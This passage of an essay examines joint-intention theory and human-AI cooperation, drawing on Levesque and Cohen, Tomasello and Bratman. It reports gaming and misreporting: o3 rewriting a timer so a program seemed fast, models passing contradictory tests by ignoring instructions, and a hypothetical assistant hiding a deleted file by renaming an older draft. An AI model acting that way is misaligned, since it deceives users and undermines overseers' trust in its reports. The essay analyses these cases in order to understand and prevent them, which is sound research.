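Participants can share a goal for different reasons. Politicians from rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's motives unacceptable. An assistant could therefore share the goal of a tidy folder without caring about Priya's opinion of the user. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an activity may no longer count as shared if one side takes part in order to control the other.

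### The duty to tell the partner

Joint work can fail even when both sides have good intentions. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes two imaginary drivers, A and B. A leads until B recognises the route home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this.

If A realises that they don't know where B lives, A must give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. The arrangement is fragile even if neither driver would do that. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and keep driving despite the engine trouble.

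Levesque and colleagues fix the problem by changing what each driver is committed to. They say that a party has a "weak goal" if one of these is true:

- It doesn't believe that the goal has been reached, and it wants to reach it.
- It believes that the goal has been reached, and it wants both parties to believe this mutually.
- It believes that the goal is impossible, and it wants both parties to believe this mutually.

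Two parties then have a joint persistent goal if

1. they mutually believe that they haven't reached it yet,
2. they mutually believe that both want to reach it, and
3. they go on mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that the goal is reached, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone.

The definition needs the weak goal because partners can learn different things. If the third condition required both to keep wanting the original goal, the commitment would end as soon as A privately found the goal impossible, without B knowing. With the weak goal, A's commitment to leading B home becomes a commitment to tell B that it is impossible. Levesque and colleagues prove this as a theorem and use it to explain why contracts usually specify something concrete to deliver. The other party must be able to see that the agreed goal has been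 met.

Smith and Cohen show in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* that a request followed by a confirmation is enough to establish a shared goal, assuming, among other things, that both parties are sincere. When the user asks the assistant to clear out the old drafts and it replies "OK", each takes on duties to the other. The assistant must report that it has finished, or that it can't finish without destroying the only copy of the document. If Priya cancels the meeting and the user no longer needs the folder tidied, the user should tell the assistant.

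The EnactToM agent that opened the fridge without telling anyone reached its goal but failed in this duty, as did the assistant that archived the comments without leaving a note.

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, describe all this communication as an overhead that the parties accept because it protects the joint work against certain failures and misunderstandings. The duty to communicate covers the state of the goal, not every file the assistant touches. But the 1990 theory assumes that the parties can always reach mutual belief eventually, which is doubtful at two in the morning, when the user may be asleep. A note in the folder is a reasonable substitute, but it becomes common ground only once the user has read it and the assistant has some sign of that, so the assistant shouldn't treat the note as permission to delete anything.

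### Shared goals before language

Researchers in cooperative AI treat language understanding as one of several requirements for cooperating well with people. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that human language depends on an older ability to cooperate.

Tomasello's best evidence, in *Communicating Without Conventions*, comes from pointing. When an ape is looking for hidden food and a human points to the right bucket, the ape often looks at the bucket but then chooses at random. If the human instead reaches for the bucket as a competitor, the ape immediately infers that the food is inside. It can work out what the human is trying to get, but not that the human is trying to help. Infants understand the helpful point at 12 to 14 months, before they have much language. One child of 13 and a half months pointed to a fruit basket while her mother was searching for a fridge magnet, which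 was under the fruit.

Tomasello concludes that people could communicate without words because they already had shared goals, joint attention and a motive to help. On this view, conversation is itself joint work, and the shared goal is to get the message across.

*Understanding and Sharing Intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) argues that understanding intentions isn't sufficient for human-like collaboration. Apes understand a good deal about what others want and see, but they don't collaborate as people do. People also have a motive to share goals and experiences.

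Experiments with dropped objects soon found that chimpanzees do help others, contradicting the 2005 paper's claim that apes don't help others in their efforts. Some researchers argue that great apes also form joint goals and make joint commitments, though the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that this is disputed. These objections apply less to the pointing experiments, because an ape could be willing to fetch a stick for someone and still not grasp that a gesture is meant to inform it. The evolutionary part of the argument, in which early humans began to forage together some 400,000 years ago, is harder to test, and Tomasello accepts that other accounts are possible.

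Unlike people, language models learned language without first collaborating with anyone. They learned it from text by people who already had shared goals. This may be enough for them to pick up cooperative habits along with the words. It may also leave them with fluent language but a much weaker form of the cooperation that language depends on in people. Poelitz and colleagues raise this second possibility, pointing out that a model can repeat a partner's names for things, which looks like grounding, without any shared plan or goal.

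### What a system could do by behaviour alone

Nobody has shown that an assistant has intentions of Bratman's kind, but his theory may not require them. Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together and doesn't claim that they are necessary. He allows that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same function, so it makes sense to ask what that function is and whether a system performs it.

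| Condition | Behaviour that would meet it with the drafts | Behaviour that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual responsiveness | Working with the names the user has just given the files | Following a list made before the user renamed them |
| Plans that fit together | Finding out whether the user wants the drafts archived or deleted | Sorting them in a way the user will have to undo |
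| Mutual support | Leaving a link to the signed comments | Treating the comments as the user's problem |
| Telling the partner | Reporting that the final version is missing | Stopping quietly, or reporting only that the folder is tidy |
| Commitment to the joint activity | Keeping to the purpose when the work is tedious and nobody is checking | Making the folder look tidy without doing the work |

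A tester could observe most of these in a single night by watching the files and messages. Commitment is harder to observe because it concerns what the assistant would do if circumstances changed. In Searle's park example, picnickers running from the rain and dancers performing a piece move identically, but if the rain stopped halfway, the picnickers would turn back and the dancers would keep going. A tester can change the assistant's circumstances by removing supervision, offering an easy way to fake the result, or cancelling the meeting, and see what it does. Behaviour can therefore provide good evidence of commitment if the tester looks at enough situations.

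The assistant can't meet every condition for a joint goal by itself. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, each party must have the goal of acting together, and both must know that they share it. A user who sees the assistant as a tool, like a delete button, doesn't have that goal, however well the assistant behaves.

The entry also says that a joint commitment entitles each party to rebuke the other for not doing its part. If shared goals always involved such obligations, the assistant might not be able to share one, because it is unclear whether a machine can owe anyone anything. Bratman denies that they always do. In his example, the members of a string quartet have all been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they have no obligations to one another, yet they play together well. His view seems right for the drafts, since the user needs an assistant that reliably does its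 part more than one that can be blamed.

### How people and AI do together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, but considerably better than people working without AI.

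Two of the experiments show how this happens. In one, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, but together they reached only 69%, so people must have overruled the AI too often when it was right. In the other, which involved identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Across all the experiments, combinations tended to beat the better partner when that partner was the human, probably because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

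Poelitz and colleagues link these losses to failures to establish common ground. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't measure common ground. In many of the experiments, the AI only offered a prediction that the person could accept or reject, which left little room for mutual responsiveness. The losses were also concentrated in decision tasks, and results were better when the task was to create something, such as text. We can infer little from these figures about the assistants of December 2026, which can discuss a task and do much of it themselves.

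In *Quantifying Human–AI Synergy* (2025), Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann studied what the human contributes to joint work. They had data from 667 people who answered questions alone and with a language model, and estimated each person's ability in each setting. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with the AI but no better alone. When a person showed more perspective-taking than usual, the AI's next response tended to be better.

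That variation within one person makes the finding more convincing, since it can't come from some people being cleverer than others. The questions could still explain it, because a person may write a more considerate message about a topic they understand well. But the finding fits Bratman's picture, in which both parties have to adjust. People don't always adjust for a machine. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

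Prompting can also help a model adapt to its partner. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. A fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 mostly chose its own preferred option, even when its partner alternated. When the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing, it began to alternate and coordinated better with people.

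GPT-4, released in 2023, did well in games that reward self-interest. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues offer a reason why a system might do well in such games but not in cooperative ones. A competitor only needs to anticipate what the other will do, while collaborators have to form a goal that neither had at the start and then fit their plans together. GPT-5's success against rock-paper-scissors programs is therefore weak evidence that it would be a good partner.

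On long tasks, an agent also has to keep hold of its goal. Rauno Arike and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) by giving agents a goal in a simulated trading job and then exposing them to pressures that favoured other goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context. In the same way, an assistant deleting old files might delete the next one because it had deleted the last 300. Current agents work for much longer than the ones tested, so these results can't show how far current agents drift.

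### Grasping a goal without serving it

In the failures described so far, the assistant loses track of its partner. It could also fail by tracking its partner well but using that knowledge for something other than their shared goal.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can give others particular beliefs through actions alone. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but couldn't persuade them by talking. One goal might be for Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. A model could let Liam watch Ava go in, send Liam away, and then move Ava somewhere else. Harder goals involved beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

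Six models and 40 people attempted 600 such tasks, with each person doing 15. For every task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had already been achieved and asked the models questions about it. The table covers the 440 tasks with at least one false belief. To pass the question version, a model had to answer every question correctly.

| | Answered the questions | Brought the beliefs about |
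|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Three of the models were far better at answering questions than at acting, much like the models that recognised what Mary didn't know about the crisps but mispredicted what she would do. GPT-5 had no such gap. It succeeded by acting in 74 cases where it got the questions wrong, so a test with only questions would have underestimated it. GPT-5 was also the only model to beat the people, whose results fell between those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison with people is loose because they used a drag-and-drop display and had first passed two simple screening tasks.

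The ability to plan actions that change what someone believes is useful to an honest assistant. It can leave a note where the user will see it first thing in the morning, so that the user learns something true. But an assistant that had accidentally deleted the only copy of a document could save an older draft under the final version's name. The user would go on believing that the document was safe, even though the assistant hadn't told a lie in words.

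People and models did better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive sign for alignment. This is only slightly reassuring, because false beliefs are harder to produce when the planner has to control what the character doesn't see, and that difficulty doesn't show whether a model would be inclined to produce them. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model tested. The researchers told the models which beliefs to bring about, so the experiment measured ability and, as they acknowledge, not inclination.

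Evidence about whether models are inclined to keep to a shared goal comes from cases where they game their tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 rewrote the timer so that the program always seemed fast. METR found such behaviour in about 30% of o3's runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. The model could see how the research tasks would be scored, which probably explains much of the difference. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

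*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) measured the same tendency with programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring what the user asked for. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. The rate depended a good deal on how the researchers worded the instructions and on whether the model could edit the tests, so it isn't a fixed trait of the model. Both studies used models at least a year older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

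### A failure of understanding or of training

If o3 understood what the user wanted when it rewrote the timer, then understanding an intention isn't enough to serve it. But being able to say what the user wanted doesn't show that o3 understood at the time. A model may answer correctly when asked and never consider the user's wishes while it works, as happened with Llama 2's predictions in rock-paper-scissors. A reminder should help such a model, and the effect of wording in ImpossibleBench suggests that it sometimes does.

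The natural reply is that training caused the problem and that the models' understanding was fine. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model in training can solve a task honestly 40% of the time, and that a grader gives 1 for a result it accepts, 0 for an honest failure and −1 for tampering it detects. If the grader detects tampering with probability d, then

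- expected reward for honest work = 0.4
- expected reward for tampering = (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d.

Tampering earns more reward than honest work whenever d is below 0.3. With d at 0.1, it earns 0.8, twice as much, so training will strengthen it. This is true whether or not the model knows what the user wants. A better grasp of intentions could even increase the incentive to tamper, because a model that can predict what the grader will notice can lower d. Sycophancy arises in a similar way, with a human rater in place of the grader.

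The reply is probably right about the cause, but it still implies that understanding isn't enough, because a system needs both an accurate grasp of the user's goal and training that makes it act on that goal. This is close to the distinction Tomasello and his colleagues drew between reading intentions and being motivated to share them. The reply matters more for the remedy, since more practice at working out what people want would have done little for o3, which could already give the right answer.

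Cohen and Levesque's duty to tell suggests that training should reward honest reports of failure. In the example, a model that tries honestly and fails gets nothing for admitting it. Suppose the grader gives r for an honest report that the model couldn't do the task. The expected reward for honest work is then 0.4 + 0.6r, which is more than 0.8 once r is above two-thirds. At r = 0.7 it is 0.82, while a model that gave up without trying would get only 0.7, so trying would still bring a higher reward. Real developers don't know these probabilities, and they would have to check that the reports were true. For the office assistant, this change would mean rating "I left one file because it's the only copy" above an empty folder.
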